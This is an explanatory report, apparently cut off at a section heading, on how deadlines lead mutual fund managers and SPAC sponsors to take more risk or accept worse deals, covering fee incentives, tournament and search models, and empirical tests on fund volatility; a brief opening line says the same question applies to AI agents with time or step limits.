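# Deadlines and risk-taking by fund managers, SPAC sponsors and AI agents

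## How fund rankings and SPAC deadlines work

A mutual fund pools many investors' savings, which a professional manager invests. A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, is a listed company with no business of its own. It raises cash on the stock market, looks for a private company to merge with, and returns the cash if it has not merged by a set date. Mutual funds and SPACs have little in common except that the people who run them work to deadlines. Fund managers compete in rankings that usually run from January to December. A SPAC's sponsor, the person or firm that sets it up and looks for the merger, typically has 18 to 24 months. Managers and sponsors both handle other people's money and can tell well before the deadline whether they are succeeding. Since the 1990s, finance researchers have studied what people in this position do when they are falling short. The same question now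 applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools to complete a task, because people often give them a fixed limit of time or steps.

### Fund fees and the flow of money

A mutual fund belongs to its investors. Each share is a claim on part of the portfolio, so investors receive the gains and bear the losses. A management company runs the fund and deducts a yearly fee from it, normally a fixed percentage of the fund's assets. The portfolio manager who picks the securities is usually an employee of that company, which pays the manager a salary and a bonus.

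Because the fee is a percentage of the fund's assets, the company earns more when the fund grows, whether from investment gains or new money. A fund with $1 billion in assets and a 1% fee earns the company $10 million a year. If its investments gain 10%, the fee rises by $1 million. If new investors then add $200 million, the fee rises by another $2 million, and the larger fund costs the company little more to run. A good record can therefore earn the company more by attracting new money than through the gains themselves.

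Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2009), in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, measure this new money, which researchers call flow, as the growth in assets that the fund's own return does not explain:

flow = (assets at end − assets at start × (1 + return)) ÷ assets at start

The fund in the example starts with $1 billion, earns 10% and ends with $1.3 billion, so its flow is (1.3 − 1.1) ÷ 1, or 20%.

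Several studies summarised by Huang and colleagues found that investors put large sums into the funds with the very best results but do not withdraw money from poor performers to the same degree. One likely reason is that advertisements and published lists feature the top few funds. Another is that anyone can buy a winning fund, but only people who already own a losing one can sell it, and they may keep it out of inertia or to avoid a tax bill. The imbalance between inflows and outflows seems stronger for young funds and for funds from small management companies.

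The result is a convex payoff, one that rises more for doing very well than it falls for doing badly. Suppose that the $1 billion fund would gain $200 million of new money by finishing near the top of its ranking, keep its size by finishing in the middle, and lose $100 million by finishing near the bottom. Leaving investment returns aside, next year's fee would be $12 million, $10 million or $9 million. A manager heading for the middle would bring the company $10 million by changing nothing, but an average of $10.5 million by making a bet with even chances of finishing near the top or the bottom. The company gains on average even if the bet doesn't improve the fund's expected return, in which case investors carry more risk without compensation.

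Risk-shifting is a change in the risk of a portfolio or decision that benefits the person making the change but not the client. Huang and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any change in a fund's volatility (how widely its returns swing). Among 2,335 US equity funds between 1980 and 2006, 27.1% changed their annualised volatility by more than 2.5 percentage points in a given quarter. The long-run average volatility was 17.9%. A manager can change a fund's volatility by moving cash into shares, by switching to shares that rise and fall more than the market, or by concentrating on a few companies or industries. The size of the change does not reveal the manager's motive, since a manager who has found a few excellent companies will also end up with a more concentrated portfolio.

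The calendar year matters to fund managers because newspapers and data firms publish annual league tables, funds advertise their calendar-year returns, and management companies commonly set bonuses once a year. The ranking period is the time over which funds compete before the ranking restarts, in this case from 1 January to 31 December. A fund below the median of its peers at the end of June is a midyear loser, and one above it is a midyear winner. Each has six months to change its place. The year-end deadline is fairly soft, because funds don't close on 31 December and investors can also look up returns over the past three or five years, which still include a bad December after the new ranking period begins.

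### The life of a SPAC

SPACs boomed in 2021, when 613 of them raised $162.5 billion, according to Gahng, Ritter and Zhang's *SPACs* (2023). The market then collapsed and has partly recovered. In 2025, 144 new SPACs raised about $30 billion, the most since the boom, according to Bloomberg's *Deal-Starved SPACs Flood Market in 2026 Following Bonanza Year* (2026). Boardroom Alpha's *SPAC IPO tracker* (2026) listed 158 more, raising $30.6 billion, for 2026 up to the start of December, although only six of those came in October and none in November. Mergers have not kept pace with the new SPACs. In late September 2026, 263 SPACs with a combined $56.9 billion were still looking for a merger, and only 35 mergers had closed that year, according to AUM Advisors and MBP Global's *Europe SPAC Summit 2026 Invites European Private Companies* (2026), a press release for an event that promotes such mergers.

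A SPAC of ordinary size might sell 20 million units to the public at $10 each, raising $200 million in its initial public offering (IPO). Each unit consists of one share and, usually, a fraction of a warrant, which is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, almost always $11.50, within five years after the merger. The warrant pays off if the merged company does well and expires worthless if there is no merger. Some units also include a right to receive a fraction of a share for free once a merger closes. RTTNews reported in *SPACCircle Acquisition Prices 10 Mln IPO At $10/unit, Raises $100 Mln* (2026) that a small SPAC that went public in October 2026 offered a whole warrant and half a free share with every $10 unit.

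The whole $200 million goes into a trust account, which holds US government securities. The money can leave the trust only to fund a merger, to pay shareholders who redeem their shares, or to pay everyone back in a liquidation, so the sponsor cannot spend it on salaries or travel.

Underwriters, the banks that sell the units, charge 5.5% of the proceeds, which is $11 million here. They collect 2% ($4 million) at the IPO and receive the other 3.5% ($7 million) only if a merger closes. The sponsor covers the initial fee and the cost of the search by buying warrants or units privately at the time of the IPO. Gahng and colleagues estimate that the average sponsor puts $7.5 million at risk, so $7 million is a reasonable approximation.

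In return, the sponsor gets the promote, a block of shares that usually makes up 20% of the SPAC and has no claim on the trust. In this SPAC, the sponsor would hold 5 million shares and the public 20 million. The sponsor would have paid about $25,000 for its shares, or half a cent each.

The sponsor then searches for a target, which SPAC rules do not allow it to have picked beforehand. The charter usually allows 18 to 24 months, though National Law Review's *SPAC 4.1* (2026) puts the current range at 12 to 24, with 36 months as the outer limit under stock exchange rules. Some charters let the sponsor extend the deadline within that limit by paying into the trust. Otherwise the shareholders must vote for an extension, and those who object can take their money back at that point. Aeon Acquisition I, a SPAC looking for a European sports or media business, has until 4 June 2027, and its sponsor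 can add three months twice without a shareholder vote, according to Dnews' *Nasdaq-Listed Aeon Acquisition Faces Deadline to Seal European Sports Deal* (2026). At the end of September 2026, the SPAC had $145 million in trust and less than $300,000 outside it.

Gahng and colleagues argue that a SPAC's deadline limits how long investors' cash can sit idle. They add that it also gives a sponsor who is about to lose everything a reason to pursue an unpromising deal. In their account, shareholders' right to redeem their shares remedies this problem. When the sponsor proposes a merger, each public shareholder can hand back the share for its portion of the trust, $10 plus interest, and keep the warrant.

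Shareholders also vote on the merger, but the vote is a weaker check than it looks because they can vote in favour and still redeem their shares. The warrants are worth something only if the merger goes through, so investors who plan to redeem have a reason to approve it even if they would not want to own shares in the merged company (Leal, Lin and colleagues, *Clauses with Claws*, 2026).

Most of the original investors leave. *A Sober Look at SPACs* (Klausner, Ohlrogge and Ruan, 2021) examined all 47 SPACs that merged between January 2019 and June 2020. The median SPAC paid out 73% of its IPO money in redemptions, and many investors who did not redeem sold their shares. Those who redeemed earned an average of 11.6% a year with no risk of loss, mainly from the free warrants and rights. Redemptions have since risen. According to National Law Review, the median merging SPAC had over 90% of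 its public shares redeemed in every quarter of 2025.

If holders redeem 90% of the shares in the example, 2 million public shares and $20 million remain. The sponsor still has 5 million shares, now 71% of the total, and the underwriters' deferred $7 million does not normally shrink. The SPAC would therefore bring $13 million to the merger, less than $2 for each share nominally valued at $10. To make up the shortfall, sponsors look for large investors who will buy new shares when the deal closes, an arrangement called a PIPE (private investment in public equity). Even with that money, the median SPAC that Klausner and colleagues studied delivered only $5.70 a share in cash, after subtracting fees and the value of the warrants.

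High redemptions can stop a bad merger, because the target usually requires a minimum amount of cash. But targets often waive this condition, so redemption protects the shareholders who redeem better than it stops the merger.

### What a merger and a liquidation pay

The sponsor of the $200 million SPAC has put in $7 million and holds 5 million promote shares. The table shows what each side gets at different share prices after the merger. It leaves out the sponsor's private warrants, which would add to its gain if the shares did well, and the very small amount it paid for the promote shares.

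| Outcome | Value of the promote | Sponsor's profit or loss | Public shareholder who stays | Public shareholder who redeems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good merger, shares at $12 | $60 million | +$53 million | $12 | $10 plus interest |
| Mediocre merger, shares at $8 | $40 million | +$33 million | $8 | $10 plus interest |
| Bad merger, shares at $3 | $15 million | +$8 million | $3 | $10 plus interest |
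| Liquidation | nothing | −$7 million | $10 plus interest | $10 plus interest |

A mediocre merger leaves the sponsor $40 million better off than liquidation would, but leaves a shareholder who stays $2 a share worse off. Even the bad merger makes the sponsor a profit. By the time the deadline is close, the $7 million is already spent, so on money alone the sponsor does better with a merger at any share price above zero than with liquidation. The sponsor still prefers a good deal to a bad one, but its interests conflict with the shareholders' when the choice is between a bad deal and none.

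Real sponsors do somewhat less well than this. Gahng and colleagues found that sponsors gave up an average of 17% of their promote shares and 19% of their private warrants to complete a merger, and more when redemptions were high. Some SPACs also have contract clauses that tie the sponsor's reward more closely to later results, and a sponsor who hopes to launch another SPAC has a reputation to protect. But the pattern in the table still appears in the data. Gahng and colleagues estimated that sponsors made an average net gain of $51 million across 162 SPACs, including nine that liquidated. People who bought shares in the merged companies on the first day of trading lost an average of 11.3% over a year, while the market rose by 19.4%.

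Liquidation was rare before the glut of SPACs in 2020 and 2021. In the eighteen months that Klausner and colleagues covered, 47 SPACs merged and only six failed to. The glut made liquidation more likely, and by early 2023 Gahng and colleagues expected far more liquidations among the SPACs still looking for a merger target.

### Choosing a risk and choosing a deal

A fund manager already holds a portfolio and can make it safer or riskier on any trading day. A SPAC sponsor has nothing to adjust until a possible target turns up, and must then either take the deal or turn it down and keep looking in the time that remains. The sponsor's acceptance threshold, the lowest quality of deal they will accept at a given moment, can drift as the deadline approaches, and Leal and colleagues did find that share prices react worse to mergers announced late.

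The two dates also differ in the consequences of a poor result. A fund that finishes the year near the bottom still exists in January and charges its fee, while a sponsor whose deadline passes with no deal receives a liquidation payoff of zero.

The harm to the client also differs. A fund manager who doubles a bet in October may leave the fund's expected return unchanged, and the investors may even gain. But when a SPAC sponsor lowers the threshold for a deal, the company acquired is worse on average, and the shareholders who stay in bear the cost.

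## Theory: when a deadline makes more risk or a worse deal pay

A fund that trails its rivals in June can pass them by December through better investing or through luck. Luck helps only if the fund's returns differ from theirs, since a fund that holds the same shares as the leader stays the same distance behind. A manager with no special skill can still choose how much the fund's investments differ from its rivals', and the benefit of doing so depends on how much of the year is left.

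### The odds of catching up

Tracking error is the volatility of a fund's return relative to its benchmark or rivals. Suppose that a fund is L percentage points behind the leader, has a tracking error of s points a year against it, and has τ years left. From here on, the fund can expect to do neither better nor worse than the leader. Lucky and unlucky days partly cancel out, so the spread of likely outcomes grows with the square root of time, to s√τ. If the relative return follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

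chance of catching up = Φ(−L ÷ (s√τ))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below x. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1) is about 16%. For a gap of 5 points, the formula gives these chances:

| Tracking error | Six months left | Three months left | One month left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 24% | 16% | 4% |
| 20% | 36% | 31% | 19% |

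With six months left, doubling the tracking error from 5% to 10% triples the chance of catching up, to 24%. A manager who still has the same gap at the end of November needs a tracking error of about 24.5% to have the same chance. The chance never reaches 50%, however large the tracking error. The leader has the opposite incentive, because any extra difference between the two funds makes losing the lead more likely.

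For a manager who cares only about finishing ahead, the bet can be worth making even if it loses money on average. Suppose that raising tracking error from 5% to 10% lowers the fund's expected return by 2 points a year. Over six months, the manager then effectively has a 6-point gap to close and a 20% chance of closing it. That is still far better than the 8% chance with the lower tracking error, though the investors are worse off on average and carry more risk.

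The incentive to take a little more risk rises and then falls as the deadline approaches. For a manager with a tracking error of 10%, one more point of tracking error raises the chance of catching up by 2.0 percentage points with six months left, 2.3 with three months left, 1.6 with one month left and about 0.04 in the last week. To still have a 24% chance in that week, the manager would need a tracking error of about 51%. A manager whose mandate allows only small changes therefore has the most reason to make them in the autumn and hardly any by Christmas.

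### Reaching a goal by a fixed date

A real manager can also change the bet every day as the gap widens or narrows. Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, solved a problem of this kind. An investor divides money between a risky asset and a safe one and wants the highest possible chance of reaching a given level of wealth by a fixed date. The best share to hold in the risky asset is

φ(Φ⁻¹(z)) ÷ (zσ√(T − t))

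where σ is the risky asset's volatility and T − t is the time left in years. The letter z stands for the investor's wealth divided by the discounted goal, which is the sum that would grow to the goal at the safe rate of interest. An investor with z = 1 can put everything in the safe asset and be sure of success. The function φ gives the height of the bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84 because 80% of the curve lies below that point.

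For example, an investor has 80% of the discounted goal and can buy an asset with 20% volatility. The height of the curve at 0.84 is 0.28. With a year left, the share of wealth in the asset is 0.28 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2), or 175%, so the investor borrows an amount equal to 75% of their wealth to buy more of it. With a month left and the same shortfall, the share is 606%.

| Wealth ÷ discounted goal | Risky share, one year left | Risky share, one month left |
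|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 399% | 1,382% |
| 0.80 | 175% | 606% |
| 0.95 | 54% | 188% |
| 0.99 | 13% | 47% |

The investor takes more risk when further behind the target and when less time remains. An investor close to the target takes little risk, though this too rises as the deadline approaches.

This strategy has the same payoff as a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if the asset finishes above a certain price and nothing otherwise. If the risky asset earns no more on average than the safe one, an investor with 80 cents has an 80% chance of reaching a goal of one dollar. The chance is the same with a year left as with a month left, because the investor borrows more when there is less time. In the other 20% of cases the investor loses everything, while the safe asset would have delivered 80 cents for certain.

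The share does not depend on the asset's expected return, but a higher expected return raises the chance of success. If the asset is expected to beat the safe rate by 6 percentage points a year, the chance of success is 87% with a year left and 82% with a month left.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The investor trades continuously and at no cost, the price never jumps, and a lender will supply any amount at the safe rate, even to someone whose position in the asset is already six times their wealth. Without borrowing, the investor with a month left would need the asset to rise 25% to reach the goal, roughly four times its monthly standard deviation. The investor also treats missing the goal by a dollar as being as bad as losing everything. *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) relaxes that last assumption by letting the penalty depend on the size of the shortfall, so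 that the investor can be more or less averse to risk.

Few mutual fund managers can borrow on this scale, and few would risk losing everything to finish first. Browne's result is most useful as a limiting case, showing how much risk someone would take if they cared only about reaching the goal and faced no constraints.

### Convex pay with and without an end date

Browne's investor has both a deadline and an all-or-nothing reward, so it is unclear from that example which one causes the gambling. Hedge fund pay helps separate the two. A hedge fund manager typically takes 20% of any gain above the fund's high-water mark, the highest value it has reached. After a loss, the manager earns no performance fee until the fund has recovered. Drechsler (2014), in *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks*, describes this as the main form of pay in the industry. This pay is convex because the manager shares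 in new gains but does not pay back a share of losses.

Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-Water Marks*, found that when such a contract has no fixed end, a manager who cares only about average pay keeps a constant fraction of the fund in risky assets, as an ordinary risk-averse investor would, rather than taking unlimited risk. A failed gamble would leave the fund far below its mark and delay every later fee, and without a final date there are always later fees to protect.

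The manager in this model holds a constant share in the risky asset, but that share can be large. Drechsler notes that the manager behaves like an investor whose risk aversion is fixed at a level below one. If a risky asset has 20% volatility and an expected return 4 points above the safe rate, an investor with a risk aversion of one would hold 100% of their wealth in it, and an investor with a risk aversion of one half would hold 200%. That share stays at 200% as the months pass, whereas the share for Browne's investor climbed from 175% to 606%. Panageas and Westerfield conclude that option-like pay leads to risk-seeking only when combined with a finite horizon.

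Hodder and Jackwerth (2004), in *Incentive Contracts and Hedge Fund Management*, restore an end date. Their manager is fairly risk-averse, owns 10% of the fund and can adjust the portfolio about once a day for three months. On the other 90%, the manager earns a 2% yearly fee plus 20% of gains above the mark. The fund closes if its value falls to half the mark. With only a proportional stake, the manager would always hold 200% of the fund in the risky investment, and an outside investor with the same risk preferences would want the same. The investment's volatility is only 5%, so this position is less extreme than it sounds.

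Under the full contract, a manager below the high-water mark takes very large risks to push the fund over it before the three months end. A little above the mark, the manager cuts risk sharply to protect the fee. The fund's final returns therefore cluster in two groups. Even a small penalty for hitting the closing value greatly reduces the risk the manager takes when the fund is far down.

A longer contract removes only part of this incentive. *Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk Taking of Hedge Funds* considers a version of the same model that runs for several years, with fees calculated at the end of each. In that version, sudden changes in risk near the mark are no longer optimal, but gambling can still be optimal when the fund has fallen very low.

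Risk aversion makes the effect of convex pay less predictable. In *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, Carpenter (1999) studied a risk-averse manager who receives a share of the fund's value above a benchmark at a fixed date. Such a manager aims to finish either far above or far below the benchmark.

For example, suppose a $100 million fund has a benchmark of $100 million. The manager has $5 million of outside wealth, earns 20% of anything above the benchmark, and values each percentage increase in personal wealth equally. If the fund is certain to finish at $120 million, the manager ends with $9 million. A fair bet could instead take the fund to about $199 million with a 60% chance or to zero with a 40% chance. The manager would then end with about $25 million or $5 million, and finds this as good as a certain $13 million. By the same reasoning, the manager rejects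 every final value between zero and $199 million, because a bet that ends at one or the other is more attractive.

The option also exposes the manager's own wealth to the fund's swings, and a risk-averse manager may want to offset that. Carpenter found that the manager sometimes chooses less volatility than when trading a personal account, and that a larger share of the gains makes the manager reduce volatility further. According to the NYU Stern lecture slides *Managerial Risk Incentives*, as the evaluation date nears, the risky share of the fund's remaining assets settles at a moderate level if the fund is heading for a finish above the benchmark, but grows without limit if it is heading for a finish below. When the evaluation date is very far away, the manager starts with the same portfolio as someone without the option.

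A mutual fund manager falls between these cases. Rankings restart every January, so a manager who expects to stay ten years has future fees or bonuses to protect. A manager who expects to leave at the end of the year is much more like the manager with a three-month contract.

What happens to a manager who fails also matters, and Drechsler's model shows how much. Clients dismiss the manager if the fund falls below a set fraction of its high-water mark. Writing X for the fund's value divided by the mark, the slides from NYU Stern give the best risky share as

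(expected excess return ÷ σ²) × (X − D) ÷ (aX)

where a is the manager's basic aversion to risk and D depends on the terms of dismissal. If dismissal comes quickly and leaves the manager with little, D is positive and the manager cuts risk as the fund falls. If dismissal comes late and the manager has a good job to go to, D is negative and the manager raises it. With the asset from the earlier example and a equal to one half, a D of 0.4 gives a share of 120% at the mark and 67% when the fund has fallen to 60% of it. A D of −0.4 gives 280% and then 333%. The same fee contract can therefore produce caution or gambling in a losing fund, depending on how much the manager fears dismissal.

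### When rivals respond

The models so far leave out the leader's response. In 1996, Brown, Harlow and Starks proposed the tournament hypothesis, that midyear losers raise risk more than midyear winners in the rest of the ranking period because losers want to catch up and winners want to protect their lead. Several later models also assume that managers want to win, but predict different behavior.

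Taylor (2003), in *Risk-taking behavior in mutual fund tournaments*, analysed a game between two funds that each choose a risky or a riskless investment. Suppose one fund is 5 points ahead at midyear, and each fund then holds either shares or cash until December. If both make the same choice, the leader wins. The trailing fund wins only if it chooses differently and its investment beats the leader's by more than 5 points.

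Suppose that shares have 20% volatility and an expected return 6 percentage points a year above cash. A trailing fund beats the leader 44% of the time if it holds shares and the leader holds cash, but only 29% of the time if the holdings are reversed. Shares are therefore the trailing fund's better bet, but the leader can defeat that bet by holding shares too. If the leader always did so, the trailing fund would switch to cash, so each manager has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, the leader holds shares with a probability of 61% and the trailing fund with a probability of 39%. The leader's probability is higher because copying the trailing fund's better bet is a good way to defend a lead.

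The prediction depends on the leader having a rival to copy. Hallahan and Faff's *Tournament Behavior in Australian Superannuation Funds* summarises Taylor's theory as predicting that losing managers gamble when the benchmark is fixed and external, while winning managers gamble when it depends on what competitors do.

Basak and Makarov (2010), in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, reach a similar conclusion without two rivals having to guess each other's choices. They assume so many funds that no manager's choice affects the average. Each manager chooses between a share and a bond with the same expected return, and cannot borrow or sell short (bet on a fall in price by selling borrowed securities). New money depends on the difference between the fund's result and the industry average, and the reward is convex. A manager who is indifferent to risk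 therefore wants the fund to end up as far from the average as possible, in either direction.

Suppose the average fund is worth $100 at midyear and half of the industry's money is in shares. A 10% rise in shares then adds $5 to the average. A winning fund worth $110 gains $11 if it holds only shares, so it moves by $6 relative to the average. If it holds only bonds, it gains nothing and moves by $5. A losing fund worth $90 moves by $4 with shares and $5 with bonds. The winner does best with shares and the loser with bonds, so the winner's portfolio is more volatile.

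The losing manager in this example is still gambling, because a fund that holds only bonds while half of the industry's money is in shares has a large tracking error. But the fund has no volatility, so someone who measured only total volatility would think the manager was cautious. Basak and Makarov find that the result holds with several shares and when shares have a higher expected return than bonds. It weakens for very risk-averse managers, whose portfolios barely respond to their midyear position. If these managers can borrow and sell short, winners may even hold the less volatile portfolio.

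Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, argue that earlier theory, by studying two funds at a time, missed how additional rivals change the leader's best choice. With two equally skilled funds and a limit on how much risk each can take, the leader always does best to stop taking risk, and the other fund does best to take the maximum. With three or more funds, those behind still take the maximum, but the leader stops taking risk only if its lead is large enough, because it has to beat whichever rival turns out to be luckiest.

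In one example, a fund leads two tied rivals with six months left and a maximum tracking error of 10%. The three funds' bets are independent, and only first place counts.

| Leader's advantage | Chance of winning with no further risk | Chance of winning with maximum risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (three-way tie) | 25% | 33% |
| 2 points | 37% | 42% |
| 5 points | 58% | 55% |

The leader should stop taking risk once its advantage exceeds about 3.7 points. With one month left, about 1.5 points is enough, because the rivals have less time for a lucky run. More rivals would raise both figures. Every fund takes maximum risk in the first half of the year, because a lead is worth having if it can be secured later. The trailing funds therefore keep taking maximum risk throughout, and the approaching deadline changes only the leader's behaviour, by making it more willing to play safe.

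This model has no regular fee that falls as the fund shrinks, no dismissal and no differences in skill, and second place pays the same as last. Chen and colleagues show that the main result still holds if the prize goes to a top group of funds. The assumption that losers have nothing to lose is harder to defend, and it fits poorly with the paper's own data, in which trailing funds also reduced their risk.

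Taylor's game resembles a race between two well-known funds, while Basak and Makarov's model is closer to the situation of an ordinary manager among hundreds. Together, the models allow losers to be either more or less volatile than winners, so the general idea of a fund tournament is hard to refute by comparing the two groups. The predictions about tracking error and the size of the lead are more specific and therefore easier to test against fund data.

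### Searching for a deal before time runs out

A SPAC sponsor faces a search problem. Suppose the sponsor receives one offer each quarter for two years, eight in all. Each target's quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The sponsor sees the quality and must accept the offer or lose it for good. Accepting pays the sponsor an amount proportional to the target's quality, and liquidation pays nothing.

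Working backwards from the last offer gives the sponsor's best strategy. The sponsor accepts any eighth offer, because even a terrible deal pays more than liquidation. The average quality of that offer is 0.5, so the sponsor accepts the seventh only if its quality is at least 0.5. There is an even chance that it is, and deals above that threshold average 0.75. Otherwise the sponsor moves on to the last offer, which averages 0.5. The average of 0.75 and 0.5 is 0.625, which is the threshold for the sixth offer. In general, if the threshold at one offer is c, the threshold at the offer before it is (1 + c²) ÷ 2.

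| Offer | Chance that the search gets this far | Acceptance threshold | Average quality if accepted | Threshold with a liquidation payoff of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.820 | 0.910 | 0.847 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 66% | 0.775 | 0.888 | 0.816 |
| 4 | 51% | 0.742 | 0.871 | 0.794 |
| 5 | 38% | 0.695 | 0.848 | 0.767 |
| 6 | 26% | 0.625 | 0.813 | 0.731 |
| 7 | 16% | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.680 |
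| 8 | 8% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 |

The threshold falls slowly for more than a year and then sharply. Suppose investors break even at a quality of 0.6, so any deal below that leaves them worse off than getting their money back. The sponsor accepts such deals only on the last two offers. On the seventh, one in five accepted deals is harmful, but investors still gain on average. On the eighth, three in five are harmful, and investors lose money on average.

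Most searches end before then, so only 6.6% of searches finish in a harmful deal. That share rises to 17% with four offers instead of eight, and to 40% with two. A glut of SPACs competing for the same targets could therefore raise the share even if every sponsor had the usual two years, because each would see fewer offers. Allowing nine quarters from the start lowers the share only to 5.5%, because a longer search still has a last offer.

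The right-hand column of the table also shows the threshold the investors would choose for themselves. They get their money back in a liquidation, which is worth as much to them as a deal of quality 0.6. Their threshold falls too, because waiting becomes less valuable as offers run out. The sponsor's threshold is less than 0.03 below theirs at the first offer, 0.18 below at the seventh and 0.6 below at the eighth. The conflict of interest exists from the first day, but it has little effect on the sponsor's decisions until the deadline is close.

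### Changing what failure pays

If liquidation pays the sponsor 0.6, as much as a break-even deal would, the sponsor makes no harmful mergers. The sponsor's choices then match the right-hand column exactly, and about 10% of searches end in liquidation.

In Drechsler's hedge fund model, a good payoff after dismissal has the opposite effect and makes a manager take more risk. A manager who stops taking risk can avoid dismissal and keep collecting the yearly fee. Gambling is what might end the job, so making dismissal less painful encourages gambling. A sponsor who turns down the last offer is certain to fail, so making failure less painful makes the sponsor more willing to turn it down.

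Paying sponsors who find no deal can weaken their incentive to search, a drawback that the search model leaves out. A sponsor who gets nothing in a liquidation gains 0.836 on average from the eight offers, while one who would receive 0.6 gains only 0.258 by searching. If finding good targets takes effort, the second sponsor has much less reason to make that effort, and the payment may attract people who never intended to search.

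Investors could get the same thresholds without paying for failure by rewarding the sponsor only for quality above 0.6. A break-even deal would then pay the sponsor no more than liquidation. But this reward is convex, so it favors risky targets when the sponsor is unsure of their quality, and the sponsor rarely knows it for certain. A target certain to have a quality of 0.5 would pay the sponsor nothing, while one equally likely to have a quality of 0.2 or 0.8 would pay 0.1 on average. On the last offer, the sponsor would therefore accept the uncertain target, even though its average quality is also only 0.5.

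Redemption can also change the sponsor's payoff. If shareholders can see a deal's quality, they will take their money back whenever it is below 0.6. If the merger then fails for lack of cash, the sponsor earns nothing from a harmful deal and has no reason to propose one. But targets often waive their cash conditions, so the merger can still go ahead and the sponsor may lose only part of its promote. Suppose the sponsor loses half its reward on any deal below 0.6. On the seventh offer, such a deal pays less than 0.3, while waiting for the eighth is worth 0.41, so the sponsor turns it down. On the eighth offer, the sponsor has nothing left to wait for and half the reward is better than none, so it accepts every deal, as before.

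In a model by Feng, Luo and Michaeli, the threshold for accepting a deal falls over time even under the best contract. In the simple search above, the investors' own threshold also falls, from 0.847 to 0.6. Deal quality should therefore decline near the deadline even if the sponsor's interests matched the investors' perfectly. Evidence of a conflict has to come from deals so poor that the investors would have done better taking their money back. Luo and Sun have modelled redemption in SPACs formally.

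## Fund returns: do midyear losers raise risk?

In theory, a trailing fund can end up either more or less volatile than a leading one, so the question has to be settled with data. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented US mutual funds and found that midyear losers raised their volatility more than midyear winners did. Researchers have since repeated the test with daily returns, later years, British funds and hedge funds. Some confirmed the result, some found no such difference and a few found the reverse. Much of the dispute is about how to estimate a fund's risk from a few months of returns, and how much independent evidence a sample of several hundred similar funds contains.

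### The original test

The data ran from 1976 to 1991. Brown and Starks later explained the test to business readers in strategy+business' *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, where they describe twelve yearly contests from 1980 to 1991. For each fund and year they calculated the return from January to July and a volatility ratio:

volatility ratio = volatility of monthly returns, August to December ÷ volatility of monthly returns, January to July

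A fund whose monthly returns had a standard deviation of 4% up to July and 5% afterwards has a ratio of later to earlier risk of 1.25. According to Jans and Otten's *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry* (2005), Brown and colleagues preferred July to June as the interim date because they expected managers to revise their portfolios in the month after the second-quarter rankings came out.

They then sorted each year's funds into a table with four cells, dividing the midyear losers and the midyear winners into funds with a volatility ratio above the median and funds with a ratio below it. If a fund's position in July has no bearing on its later risk, half of the losers and half of the winners will have a high ratio, and each cell will hold 25% of the funds. The tournament hypothesis predicts more than 25% in the cell for losers with a high ratio. Because both splits are at the median,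 that one percentage fixes the other three. For 1989 to 1991, the table looked like this:

| | High volatility ratio | Low volatility ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Midyear losers | 31.22% | 18.78% |
| Midyear winners | 18.78% | 31.22% |

So 62% of the losers had a high ratio, against 38% of the winners.

The table compares funds only with each other. If markets calm down in the autumn, every fund may become less volatile, and a loser whose volatility fell by less than the median fund's still has a high ratio. A figure of 25% also doesn't prove that no losers gambled, since some may take more risk while just as many take less.

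The whole result came from 1986 to 1991, and the earlier years did not fit the hypothesis. Losers with a high ratio made up only 22.43% of funds in 1980 to 1982, and their share rose steadily to 31.22% in 1989 to 1991. Brown and colleagues attributed the rise to the growth of the industry and to investors' closer attention to performance, and Brown and Starks noted that the business press had begun to focus on fund rankings in the mid-1980s. Small funds and new funds showed the pattern more strongly than large and old ones.

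That explanation fitted the years they had, but it fitted the next few years less well. Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2001), in *On the Empirical Evidence of Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking*, repeated the test on 811 US growth funds from 1976 to 1994, with the end of June as the interim date. The percentage was well above 25% in every year from 1987 to 1991. It fell to 24.94% in 1992 and 18.75% in 1993, although the number of funds in the sample kept growing. Over all nineteen years it averaged 25.01%.

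### Monthly and daily returns

Five monthly returns are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If returns follow a normal distribution, the estimate typically misses the true value by about a third. The same five months contain roughly 105 trading days, and an estimate from daily returns typically misses by about 7%.

Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, therefore used daily returns for 230 US equity funds from 1985 to 1995. When he combined the daily returns into monthly ones, he got much the same result as Brown and colleagues. When he used the daily returns directly, the result disappeared. Losers with a high ratio did not make up significantly more than 25% of funds over the whole period or in most parts of it.

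More precise measurement should not by itself make a real effect disappear. Busse traced the difference between the monthly and daily results to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to resemble the previous day's. Some shares trade rarely, so their prices take an extra day to reflect the news, and a fund that holds many of them tends to have runs of good and bad days. These runs make monthly returns vary more than the daily variation alone would suggest.

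Suppose a fund's daily volatility is 1% and a month has 21 trading days. If each day's return is independent of the last, monthly volatility is √21, or about 4.6%. If the correlation between neighbouring days' returns is 0.2, monthly volatility is √(21 + 2 × 20 × 0.2), or about 5.4%. A fund whose correlation rose from zero to 0.2 between spring and autumn would have a monthly volatility ratio of 1.18, even though its daily volatility had not changed. If this happens more often to losers than to winners, the monthly table will seem to show losers raising their risk more than winners.

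Busse's correction removes the effect, at least for his funds and years. He used daily data, though, and Jans and Otten report that Goriaev, Nijman and Werker later found that autocorrelation distorts tournament tests less with monthly returns than with daily ones. Monthly figures also matter because a fund's final rank depends on its return over the whole autumn, and runs of good or bad days widen the range of ranks it might finish in. Those runs don't show that the manager intended to widen that range.

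### Funds that rise and fall together

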